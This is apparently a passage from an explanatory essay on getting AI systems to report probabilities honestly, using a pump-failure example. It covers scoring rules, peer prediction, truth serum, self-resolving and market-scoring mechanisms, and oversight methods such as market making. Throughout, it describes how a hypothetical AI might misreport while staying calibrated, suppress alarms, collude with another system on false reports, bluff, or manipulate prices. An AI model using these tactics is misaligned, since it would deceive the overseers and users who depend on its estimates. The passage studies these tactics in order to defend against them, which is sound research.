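All of these methods assume that past reports are a guide to the next one. But B could report honestly on routine pumps for years, and then misreport on the pump that supplies a hospital. Suppose B leads by 20 to 1, estimates that this pump has a 3% chance of failing, and reports 8% to sell a standby. Compared with an honest report, this will leave B's lead about 5% smaller if the pump survives, and larger if it fails. The effect on its record therefore gives B almost no reason to be honest about a single important case.

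A patient system can also misreport in many cases without failing a calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who must pass such a test but wants to influence decisions. The expert's forecasts must be right on average, but they can be less informative than the truth. Suppose B knows that 500 pumps have an 8% chance of failing and another 500 have a 2% chance. It can report 5.1% for all the riskier pumps and for 468 of the safer ones. About 5.1% of those 968 pumps will fail, so B remains calibrated while selling 468 unnecessary standbys. Comparing B with an honest and equally informed rival would expose this after a few hundred pumps, but it would not expose a lie told only about the hospital's pump.

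The manager can hide which case matters. If the manager asks about the hospital's pump in the same form as all the others, B must misreport on many pumps to be sure of including it, and those misreports will show in the record. This works only while B can't recognise the important case, and a capable system may identify that pump from its size or location.

The manager can also compare B's report with its past reports. If B has given about 3% to every pump with the same seal, inspection record and water supply, an 8% for the hospital's pump needs an explanation. This check is weakest for a truly new design, where B may have a legitimate reason to depart from its pattern. Good results on older pumps are also a poor guide to B's skill with a new design.

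Roth and colleagues consider a similar complaint from a person they call Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else is no comfort to Kasey. Roth and colleagues reply that when such cases are rare, a judge can send them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favorable to the person concerned. For the hospital's pump, the cautious choice would be to buy the standby for $5,000. But if the manager buys one whenever the systems disagree, a system that profits from the sale can bring it about just by disagreeing. The panel is safer, because B can force a review by disagreeing but can't decide its result.

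## Scoring when the outcome comes late or never

Suppose the manager must also choose the new pump's casing. A thicker casing costs an extra $5,000, and a crack within 30 years would cost $100,000 in today's money, so the thicker one is worth buying if the chance of a crack is above 5%. System A reports a 2% chance and System B reports 8%. The manager can promise to score both reports, but it may be 30 years before anyone knows the outcome.

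### Holding the payment until the outcome

A delay that shrinks every payment equally leaves a proper score proper, because the same report still has the best expected score. But it weakens the score relative to anything a system can gain today. At 5% interest, a charge of $10,000 times the Brier loss, due in 30 years, is worth $2,314 times the loss now. To earn a $5 commission on the thicker casing, a system could then profitably overstate the probability by up to 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points if the charge were immediate. A system that believes 2% would therefore gain by reporting just over 5%. The manager can restore the incentive by adding interest to the charge. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar remedy, in which some traders earn interest on the market value of their positions.

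The delay can also depend on the outcome. A crack settles the question on the day it appears, but it takes the full 30 years to establish that there was none. If B believes *q*, and a charge after a crack matters to it *s* times as much as an equal charge after no crack, its best report under the Brier score is

*qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*)

Suppose any crack would appear in year 15. At 5% interest, a charge in year 15 counts 2.1 times as much as one in year 30. B then does best to report 15% if it believes 8%, and 6% if it believes 3%. The manager can avoid this distortion by settling in year 30 whether or not a crack appears.

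The distortion reverses if the event might prevent payment. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a forecaster who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy and collects nothing if the firm fails. The forecaster's best report is 0%, whatever the risk. If a crack had a 50% chance of bankrupting the waterworks and cancelling the settlement, B's best report would fall from 8% to 4.2%, and the manager would buy the thinner casing. A deposit held by a third party would solve this.

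B's developer will probably have retired or retrained it long before year 30, so the charge will fall on the owner and will affect B's report only if the owner has trained B to care about it. The manager also has to choose a casing now, and a promise to score the systems later doesn't show which one is better.

### What the manager can score sooner

One option is to ask about events that are already over and hide the outcome from the forecaster. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model in training sees only evidence from before a cutoff date. A second model, which stays fixed during training, reads later evidence and determines what happened without seeing the forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same method. In its example, the model reads news up to 15 January 2026 and forecasts whether the United States will announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian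 imports before March.

This works less well over 30 years, because a current model's training data probably covers much of what happened after 1996. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models about 568 settled questions. All three gave extreme and correct forecasts on 27% of them, which Spiro took as a sign that the answers might have been in their training data. The waterworks' private maintenance logs would be a better test, if no system has been trained on them.

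The manager can also score forecasts of early signs. Suppose an inspection after one year finds hairline cracks in 50% of the casings that will later fail and 10% of the others. A's 2% then implies a 10.8% chance of hairline cracks, and B's 8% implies 13.2%. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 2.4. If one of the systems is right, the expected difference in their Brier losses falls to less than a sixth of what it was, so the manager needs many more casings to tell them apart.

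This score also doesn't ensure that the 30-year report is honest, since B could forecast the hairline cracks accurately and still misreport the risk of failure. A method called choice-matching is meant to link the early and late answers. Each respondent receives a mixture of its own score on the early question and the average score of everyone who gave the same answer to the late one. A respondent who expects those who share its view to forecast well therefore has a reason to answer the late question honestly. But if A and B give different late answers, each is alone in its group, and its late answer has no effect on its total score.

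Another option is to score B's forecast against one made a year later. The later forecast has to come from someone else, preferably someone who knows more, because B could get a perfect score against its own later forecast by repeating 8%. If B couldn't influence its later forecast, honesty would be its best choice, since an honest forecaster expects its future probability to equal its present one on average.

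### Predicting a panel of good forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with strong track records into two separate groups and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

In a test of this, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes by forecasting accurately, another by matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received prizes by lottery. The table gives median errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

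| Basis for the prize | Error of the central forecast | Error across five points of the forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |

On the central forecast, the two kinds of accuracy prize did equally well, and both beat the lottery. Prizes based on real outcomes did slightly better on the wider measure. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a panel much more skilled than themselves, whereas in the full method two similar groups predict each other. The experiment therefore supports using a good panel as a stand-in for the outcome, but provides less evidence about equally skilled groups predicting each other.

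In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 pandemic policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but no outcome could show whether the estimates were right.

The manager could score A and B against the estimate of a panel of engineers. The main danger is that a system will hide evidence the panel lacks. If B believes the probability is 8% because of a laboratory report, but expects the engineers to say 3% without it, B will expect a better score for reporting 3%. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This doesn't help if the report is confidential, so the manager should have B disclose its evidence to the panel before the engineers give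 their estimate.

Panels can also help identify good forecasters sooner. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to separate skill from luck. Lehmann describes a 2023 study by Atanasov and others that scored settled questions against outcomes and open ones against a combination of other people's forecasts. Using both kinds of score predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than using settled questions alone, although the scores on open questions were barely informative in one of the two datasets. The advantage faded as more questions settled.

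### Why paying for agreement rewards the obvious

Without a trusted panel, the simplest approach is to reward two systems when their answers match. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish used this rule in a game where two players labelled the same picture. As Lehmann explains, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just type "lynx", because the other player is unlikely to know the species.

The same thing can happen with a warning. Suppose one casing in 20 has a flaw, and each system tests the metal independently and reports "alarm" or "clear". The test raises an alarm for 80% of flawed casings and 10% of sound ones. If B's test raises an alarm, there is a 31% chance that A's has too. B therefore has a 69% chance of matching A's honest report if it says "clear", and should suppress its alarm.

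Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores a system on how well its report predicts another system's report. If B says "alarm", the manager records a 31% forecast that A will say the same. If B says "clear", the manager records 11%, the chance of an alarm from A when B's test is clear. The manager gives B a Brier score based on what A reports. If B's test raised an alarm and A is honest, saying "clear" adds (0.31 − 0.11)², or 0.04, to B's expected loss. Each system therefore does best by being honest if the other is, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium.

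It is also an equilibrium for both systems to always say "clear", because neither gains by changing its report alone. Each then has a loss of 0.012 per casing, compared with an average of 0.112 if both are honest, and the manager never hears about an alarm.

People find such arrangements quickly. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and others in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers on a fixed wage reported more truthfully. The game made coordination unusually easy and honesty took no effort, but two AI systems that handle thousands of disputes would also have plenty of chances to learn to coordinate.

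### Bayesian truth serum

To turn reports into forecasts, the manager had to know how common flaws are and how good the tests are. Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, removes this requirement by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to the geometric mean of respondents' predictions for it. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

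Suppose every system predicts that 15% of the group will say "alarm", and 30% do. Systems that said "alarm" score ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and those that said "clear" score ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The rule rewards answers that are more common than predicted. A system with an alarm expects 31% of the others to have one, while a system with a clear test expects only 11%. The system with the alarm therefore expects the group to underestimate alarms, so "alarm" is its better answer. In a large group that shares a prior, no system can expect to score higher by lying if the others are honest.

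Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train a language model not to change its answers to please users. They treated several of the model's responses to the same question as the group of respondents, so they didn't need correct answers to train on. Under pressure from a user, the share of answers the model changed fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. But the method only draws out what the model already believes, so if B honestly but wrongly believes 8%, collecting a hundred responses from B won't correct the error.

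### Self-resolving prediction markets

These methods collect separate reports and leave the manager to combine them. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a method in which forecasters build on one another's reports and the last report takes the place of the outcome. The method would work as follows for the casing.

1. The manager announces a starting probability. Systems arrive one at a time, and each reports once after seeing all earlier reports and its own evidence.
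2. After each report, the process stops with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The manager treats the last report as the truth and pays each earlier system for how much it improved on the report before it.
4. The last few systems, a number *k* fixed in advance, receive a flat fee instead.

If a system changes the probability from *p* to *q*, and the last report is *r*, it receives a multiple of

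*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is the expected improvement in its log score if *r* is the true probability. Suppose B raises A's estimate from 2% to 8%. B gains 0.038 if the process ends at *r* = 7% and loses 0.020 if it ends at *r* = 3%.

The flat fee is needed because a system can influence the reports that follow. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the first forecaster's evidence will lead it to either 49% or 99%, and the second has almost no evidence of its own. If the first believes 49% and reports it honestly, the second also reports about 49%, and the first's log score is −0.69. If the first falsely reports 99%, the second believes it and reports about 99%, and the first's score rises to −0.06, because agreement near certainty earns a higher log score than agreement near 50%. The incentive to lie disappears once enough independent evidence arrives between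 a report and the later report used to score it.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium if *k* is large enough, under these assumptions:

- Every system calculates perfectly and wants the highest expected payment, regardless of risk.
- All of them share a prior and know that they do.
- Their pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the true outcome is fixed, and different evidence always leads to different probabilities.
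- Every system has evidence of at least some minimum strength, but none has evidence that is close to conclusive.
- The pool is large enough to supply the later reports.

If each system has one metal test of the quality described above, the formula requires at least ten later reports, so A and B alone are too few. Both would receive the flat fee and have no reason to be honest, and scoring A against B would bring back the temptation to mislead. Ten more copies of A wouldn't help unless each had evidence of its own. The assumption of a common prior may also fail, since A and B may disagree because their priors differ. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also raises this problem and notes how much power the last reporter has.

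The manager could instead have ten trusted engineers report last, each with a separate test. A and B would then have reason to reveal their evidence, but ten engineers would probably cost more than the thicker casing.

Experiments provide little support so far. Lehmann describes two that tested related markets, where an asset was worth its closing price. In one, these markets were as accurate as ordinary prediction markets at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants failed a test on the rules. In the other, with 78 people, these markets were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

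### Using a small model to reward a large one

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes a method in which a weak language model acts as the judge without having to decide which answer is right. The judge estimates how probable system A's answer is, reads system B's answer, and then estimates the probability of A's answer again. B's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. For example, B scores well if its explanation of how a metal fatigues makes A's explanation easier to predict.

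Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which were computed using a judge with only 0.135 billion parameters and no access to the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

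More surprisingly, the paper claims that peer prediction resists deception better as the gap in ability between the judge and the systems grows. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when it was more than 100 times the judge's size. The paper's explanation is that a judge who can solve a problem learns little from another answer, but one who can't must rely on it. An honest answer then improves the judge's predictions much more than a misleading one.

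The pattern has exceptions, so size alone doesn't determine how well the method works. When two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model answered, one honestly and one deceptively, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so on only 44%, and a 7-billion-parameter judge on 74%.

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The tests used questions with known answers, mostly from exams, and didn't include forecasts. Estimating a casing's risk of cracking takes both reasoning and factual recall, so these results are a weak guide to how well the method would score such estimates.

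If the systems and judges share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any system a higher score on average. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many systems and many judges, all with priors drawn from the same population. A dispute between A and B with one judge has too few participants for the second result, so the theory applies only if all three share a prior.

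### Empty reports, coordination and shared errors

Some of these methods make empty agreement less attractive. In a self-resolving market, if every system repeats the starting probability, nobody improves on it and the scored systems earn nothing. Honest reports pay more on average. But this protection depends on which later report is used for scoring. Srinivasan and colleagues consider a faster version that scores each report against the one a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, the systems can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each system then earns an unlimited payment, because it changes the previous report as much as possible and exactly matches the later one. Scoring everyone against the last report limits how much the manager can lose.

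No method in Lehmann's review fully prevents coordination. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests with four systems, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored honest answers higher when one system was deceptive, but favoured deceptive answers when two or three were. A much smaller judge did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. If A and B have the same owner, the manager has no honest majority to rely on.

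Telling people that honest answers earn more can make them more honest, even if the payment rule doesn't reward honesty. In one study that Lehmann describes, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people making real donations gave 44%. A third group answered the hypothetical question after being told that a truth serum would reward honest answers, and their figure was 47%. Most studies of Bayesian truth serum test this kind of assurance, not the payments. The assurance offers little protection against a system that can calculate the payments and discover that coordinated lies earn more.

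Shared errors are harder to deal with because they require no dishonesty. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Surprising outcomes again explain part of that correlation, so a more direct measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% of the time on another, where chance would produce 13%. More accurate models shared more errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that, in a small sample of difficult science questions, models from different companies sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

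Such errors break the assumption that evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. Suppose A and ten other systems have all read in the same manufacturer's brochure that 2% of casings crack, while B has test results that point to 8%. If B expects the others to discount its results, a self-resolving market rewards B for reporting close to 2%, and the manager sees twelve systems agree. A physical test could correct the error. If the manager will run an accelerated ageing test on a random sample of casings, and the test reliably reproduces 30 years of wear, a proper score on the results gives B a reason to report 8% even if every other system reports 2%.

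## Using bets and prediction markets

The manager could also make the systems bet on a prediction market. The market's probability that the pump fails would be the price of a contract that pays $1 if it does. A market on one pump would attract few traders, so a trader might wait a long time for someone to take the other side of a bet.

### A market built from a scoring rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market that always accepts a trade. A market scoring rule displays a current probability, which anyone may change at any time. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. With the log score, a trader who moves the probability from *p* to *p*′ receives

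- *b* ln(*p*′/*p*) if the pump fails
- *b* ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it survives.

The sponsor, here the waterworks, chooses the dollar amount *b*. A larger *b* increases both the rewards for correcting the price and the sponsor's possible loss. Each trader pays off the one before, so the payments in the middle cancel, and the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first probability and the last. If the market starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*, however many trades take place.

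The table shows what happens with *b* at $1,000 if A trades first and B second.

| | If the pump fails | If it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A moves the price from 50% to 2% | −$3,219 | $673 |
| B moves it from 2% to 8% | $1,386 | −$63 |
| The waterworks | $1,833 | −$610 |

B's trade has the same effect as buying 1,449 contracts for $63, or about 4.4 cents each. B thinks the probability is 8%, so it expects to gain $53. A thinks it is 2%, so it expects B to lose $34.

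Nobody thinks the pump has a 50% chance of failing, so starting the market there wastes money. Hanson shows that sponsors minimise their expected cost by starting at their own belief. If the manager starts at 4% and is right, the waterworks pays at most $168 on average, even if the traders find out for certain what will happen. But in the worst case, where the traders become certain that the pump will fail and it does, the waterworks loses $3,219, compared with $693 if the market had started at 50%.

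The log version also keeps bets on related questions from interfering with one another. A bet that the pump will fail if the water is gritty leaves the market's probability of grit unchanged. Hanson proves that no other scoring rule does this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

### Why two traders can't settle the dispute

After B's trade, A thinks 8% is too high and expects to gain $34 by moving the price back to 2%. B then expects to gain another $53 by raising it to 8% again. If both ignore the information in the other's trades and neither runs short of money, they will keep trading until the market closes, and the final price will be the belief of whichever system traded last.

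If money is limited, the final price depends on whose deposit lasts longer. Each time A lowers the price from 8% to 2%, it risks another $1,386, while B risks only $63 each time it raises the price back to 8%. With a deposit of $10,000 each, A can afford its opening trade and then bring the price all the way back to 2% four times, while B can afford more than 150 trades. The price therefore ends at 8% whichever estimate is more accurate, because betting against an unlikely event takes more capital.

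More cautious traders would stop earlier. Suppose A and B trade directly with each other, and each bets the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. The price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 5% if they start with equal wealth. If the pump fails, B ends up with four times A's wealth. The likelihood ratio would give the same weights, so the market has reproduced the linear pool, which the manager could have calculated without it.

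The price in a two-trader market therefore shows one trader's belief, or an average of both traders' beliefs, but not whether it is accurate. Large markets do better because they attract traders with other evidence and because traders who are often wrong lose the money they need to influence prices.

### Bluffing and waiting

A trader who can trade only once does best by moving the price to match its belief, because its reward is then an ordinary proper score. A trader who can trade again later may gain by first misleading the others. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) show in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that the incentive to bluff depends on how the traders' pieces of evidence are related.

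In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a factory has made a batch of products from either good or poor materials. With good materials, 1% of the products break in the first month, and with poor ones 10% do. Each customer knows only whether their own product broke. Given the quality of the materials, whether one product breaks has no bearing on whether another does, so the customers' evidence is conditionally independent. Chen and colleagues prove that when evidence is conditionally independent, betting honestly at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium, provided each piece of evidence is informative and different evidence leads to different beliefs.

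The result reverses when each trader's evidence says nothing about the other's and the outcome depends on both. Their example uses two coins, but it works equally well with a pump that fails only if its seal and its shaft are both faulty. Each part has a 50% chance of being faulty, so the market starts at 25%. A inspects the seal, B inspects the shaft, and they trade in the order A, B, A. If A finds a sound seal, it knows that the pump can't fail. With *b* at $1,000, A has two options:

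- It can be honest and lower the price to 0%, for a certain gain of $288.
- It can bluff by raising the price to 50%, as if the seal were faulty. This costs A $405. But half the time B will find a faulty shaft and raise the price to 75%, and A then gains $1,386 by lowering it to 0%. On average, A again gains $288.

The two options are equally good only because B allows for bluffing. In this equilibrium, A bluffs a third of the time when the seal is sound. If B trusted A completely, B would raise the price to 100% when the shaft was faulty, and A could gain without limit by correcting the price.

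*The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains the difference in terms of substitutes and complements. When two pieces of evidence are substitutes, each makes the other less valuable, so a trader should profit from its own before others trade on theirs. Complements are worth more together, so a trader gains by waiting until it can use both. Chen and colleagues prove that when the evidence is complementary and traders can keep trading indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all of it after a finite number of trades.

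The proposed remedy is to shrink the payoffs of later trades by a fixed factor. In every equilibrium of the two-trader version, the price then approaches the one that full information would justify, and the expected gap between the two prices shrinks exponentially. The smaller payoffs also reduce the reward for evidence that really does arrive late. A manager with two systems could more simply let each trade once, in an order fixed in advance, and make sure neither can return under another name.

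### Traders who want to move the price

Some traders have a stake in the decisions people base on the price. If the price is 3%, and B agrees with it but earns a commission on standbys, B can raise the price to 5.1% at an expected cost of $5.31. A commission of $6 would make this worthwhile. Unlike a lone forecaster, B faces other traders, and any of them who believes the probability is 3% can expect to gain the same $5.31 by moving the price back.

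*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) describes a model in which the other traders know that a manipulator may be present but not which price the manipulator wants. Greater uncertainty about that target price can make market prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable, which encourages more traders to become informed.

Laboratory results on manipulation are mixed. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some participants had an incentive to distort the price. The others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and the manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. But Deck, Lin and Porter found in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011) that well-funded manipulators could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them.

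The best field evidence on manipulation comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. They experimented on 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where traders mostly play for reputation and charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose to make a trade that raised the price by 5 percentage points, make one that lowered it by 5, or do nothing. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up gave similar results in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars.

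One explanation is that traders treat the price as evidence. Someone who sees 8% may assume that an earlier trader knew something, and leave it alone. Manipulation was harder in markets with more traders and when another platform offered a price for the same question. A market on one waterworks pump would have few traders and no price on another platform. A five-point change is nearly as large as the gap between A's and B's estimates, and is enough to move the price across the manager's threshold.

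Suspicion of manipulation can make a prediction market less useful. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants acting as managers could base decisions on market prices. When the managers suspected manipulation, they made too little use of the prices and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating the market.

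### Betting on what the judge would conclude

All these markets need an outcome to settle the bets. Self-resolving markets use the last trader's report instead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using the conclusion the judge would reach after hearing the arguments in full. The judge usually wouldn't have to hear them, because the bets would show the likely conclusion.

Suppose a full review of the pump would cost the manager $300. A contract pays one cent for every percentage point in the probability the manager settles on after the review. A expects the review to end at 2% and will sell contracts at 2 cents. B expects 8% and will buy them at 8 cents. The manager buys 5,000 contracts from A for $100 and sells 5,000 to B for $400, which leaves $300 to pay for the review. Whatever the contracts pay, the manager collects that amount from A and passes it to B.

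If the review puts the probability at 7%, the contracts are worth $350. A sold them for $100 and loses $250, while B bought them for $400 and loses $50. Together, the losses cover the $300 cost of the review, and the system whose estimate was further from the conclusion pays more. Each system agrees to this because it expects the other to pay the full cost.

If the systems trade only a few contracts, either might accept a bad price just to influence the manager, so a gap between their prices means little. The manager therefore increases the number of contracts until the prices meet or the profit from the gap covers the cost of a review. If the prices meet, the manager uses that number and skips the review. If they don't, the systems have an incentive to settle their dispute privately, since otherwise the manager profits from their disagreement. They could do more research, consult an expert,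 or pay the manager for an opinion on a single point.

A weak judge may be unable to do a full review, so the proposal also lets the AIs bet on parts of an argument. If A claims that the inspection report rules out a leaking seal, B can offer a different summary of the report, and the two can bet on which summary the manager would find more helpful. That smaller dispute can lead to further bets. The manager reads the evidence only where the gap in prices is large enough to pay for the reading, and relies on the prices elsewhere. A later section considers debates that divide up a claim in a similar way.

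In a long argument, the systems can bet attention points instead of dollars, with each point worth one minute of the judge's time. A manager with five hours to judge the argument hands out 300 points, and a system that runs out can make no more claims. To limit the effect of luck, Christiano suggests staking at most about 1/√*N* of the total on each of *N* comparable claims. With 100 claims, the limit is 30 points each. The stakes can then total 3,000 minutes, although the manager has only 300.

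### Shaded prices and persuasive errors

The example assumes that each system quotes the amount it expects a contract to pay. But a system that does so expects no profit, so it has a reason to quote a price more favorable to itself. If A asks for 3 cents and B offers 7, the gap falls to 4 cents, and the manager needs 7,500 contracts to pay for the review. At 4.5 and 5.5 cents, the manager needs 30,000. A might then owe as much as $30,000, so a small deposit may not cover enough contracts to fund the review. If both quote 5 cents, they appear to agree on 5%, although they still expect 2% and 8%.

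Quotes also cost nothing if no review takes place, because the contracts then never pay out. The manager should therefore pay for some reviews chosen at random, including reviews of disputes where the prices met. These reviews mainly stop systems from quoting prices they would not want to honour. A system that has shaded its price towards its rival's will sometimes have to trade at that price, but the reviews won't stop shading that is profitable.

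A harder problem is that the contracts pay for predicting the manager's conclusion, even when it is wrong. If a false argument about metal fatigue would convince the manager even after a full review, the system that makes it wins the bet. An honest system that foresees this should also bet on the false conclusion, and the prices will then converge on the wrong number.

### Market making as a form of oversight

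Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, turned a related idea into a training method. One model, the market maker, predicts what a human judge will eventually believe. A second model, the adversary, produces an argument meant to change that prediction. The market maker then predicts again, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the judge reads all the arguments and gives a probability. Training rewards the market maker by the log score of each prediction against the judge's probability, and the adversary by how far each argument moved the prediction.

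For the pump, the market maker might start at 8%. The adversary cites the factory inspection, the prediction falls to 4%, and the adversary earns 4 points. If the market maker had accounted for that argument, it would have started at 4% and the adversary would have earned nothing. Training aims to produce a market maker whose first prediction already accounts for every argument the adversary could find. After training, the developer discards the adversary and asks the market maker directly.

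The adversary must choose each argument only for the reward that argument earns. Otherwise it could earn more by releasing its evidence in small pieces, or by misleading the market maker now and correcting the error later, as the bluffing traders do. Hubinger argues that this kind of short-sightedness should be easier to verify than the kind debate requires, where a model may plan within one debate but not across several.

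Critics raised several objections in the discussion that followed:

- The judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas in a debate the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. If the judge can add only two numbers at a time, checking a sum of *N* numbers takes about *N* steps, while a debate can narrow a disagreement to one pair in about log *N*. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market maker's own answers to smaller sums. But outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is smaller, and two wrong answers could support each other in a circle.
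- Training may never settle. If the market maker always gives the right answer, the adversary earns nothing. The adversary would do better to vary its arguments at random, so that the market maker can't tell which ones the judge will see. Hubinger answered that an adversary that reasons this way isn't short-sighted in the sense he requires, but whether training would produce the right kind was an open question.
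- A stable prediction may not be a correct one. An argument that persuades the judge to stop reading also makes the judge's belief stable.
- Some questions take far longer to think through than any question used in training. The market maker might then predict what the judge would believe after a few rounds, when their opinion is still close to arbitrary.

In *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tested a simplified version by prompting existing language models, without any training. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, and there was no separate judge. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the market maker's first and last answers.

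| Model family | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Common-sense questions | Moral questions about justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.1 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT | 2.7 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Llama | 5.0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The averages combine very different results. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained between 11 and 18 points on all five sets of questions, while two open-weight GPT models each lost accuracy on four of the five. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models gain most because they can follow the arguments but still have errors to correct.

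We can learn little from these results about disputes between capable systems. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trader's arguments from the effect of letting a model reconsider its answer. The tests also stopped when the last three predictions lay within 20 percentage points of one another, so 2% and 8% would count as agreement. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models were acting in good faith, so they did not test a deceptive trader, which is the case the method has to handle.

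### AI traders with real money

A judge could try to rank two systems by letting them trade on existing markets and comparing their profits. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American exchange, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for a fast version of Grok 4.1. GPT-5.2 lost 20.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9%. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so these losses don't show what an AI trader would earn now.

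The comparison between exchanges is more useful because it shows that the same forecasters could look poor or nearly average depending on where they traded. The same models also traded on Polymarket from 9 February, and they lost only 1.1% on average there. On Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets, while on Polymarket they could search for any market. They also traded far less on Polymarket, and one didn't trade there at all.

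Profits were also a noisy measure of skill. A test version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on Kalshi in early February and down 20.0% a month later. On Polymarket it won 71.4% of the bets it held until the outcome was known, but still lost 1.9% overall. A trader can win most of its bets and lose money if it pays too much for them, and the difference between buying and selling prices, often 2 to 5 cents a contract, reduces the return on every trade. A and B differ by only 6 cents a contract, so a cost of 5 cents would use up most of what either could gain by being right. Scoring the two systems' stated probabilities avoids these costs.

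### Who rules on the outcome

Every bet on an event depends on someone declaring what happened. In 2025, Polymarket traders exchanged more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. The market's rules based the outcome on a consensus of credible reporting, but Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, who decided that he had not worn a suit. Traders who had correctly predicted his outfit and how news outlets would describe it lost their money because they had not predicted the vote.

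Voters who have bet on a question have a reason to vote for their own side. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses two people who can trade on an outcome that their votes will help decide. If the second person is unlikely to trade, the first predicts the second's vote, and the price reflects the expected outcome. If the second is likely enough to trade, the two collude. The first leaves the price at a level that lets both profit, and the price no longer shows how they would otherwise have voted.

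The waterworks has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If only stops of more than 24 hours count as failures, an engineer who holds contracts could restart the pump after 23 hours, or leave it off until the next day. The person who keeps the maintenance log should therefore hold no contracts. The manager doesn't have this temptation under Christiano's scheme, because the manager buys and sells the same number of contracts and keeps the same $300 whatever the review concludes.

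## Checking a computed probability by sampling

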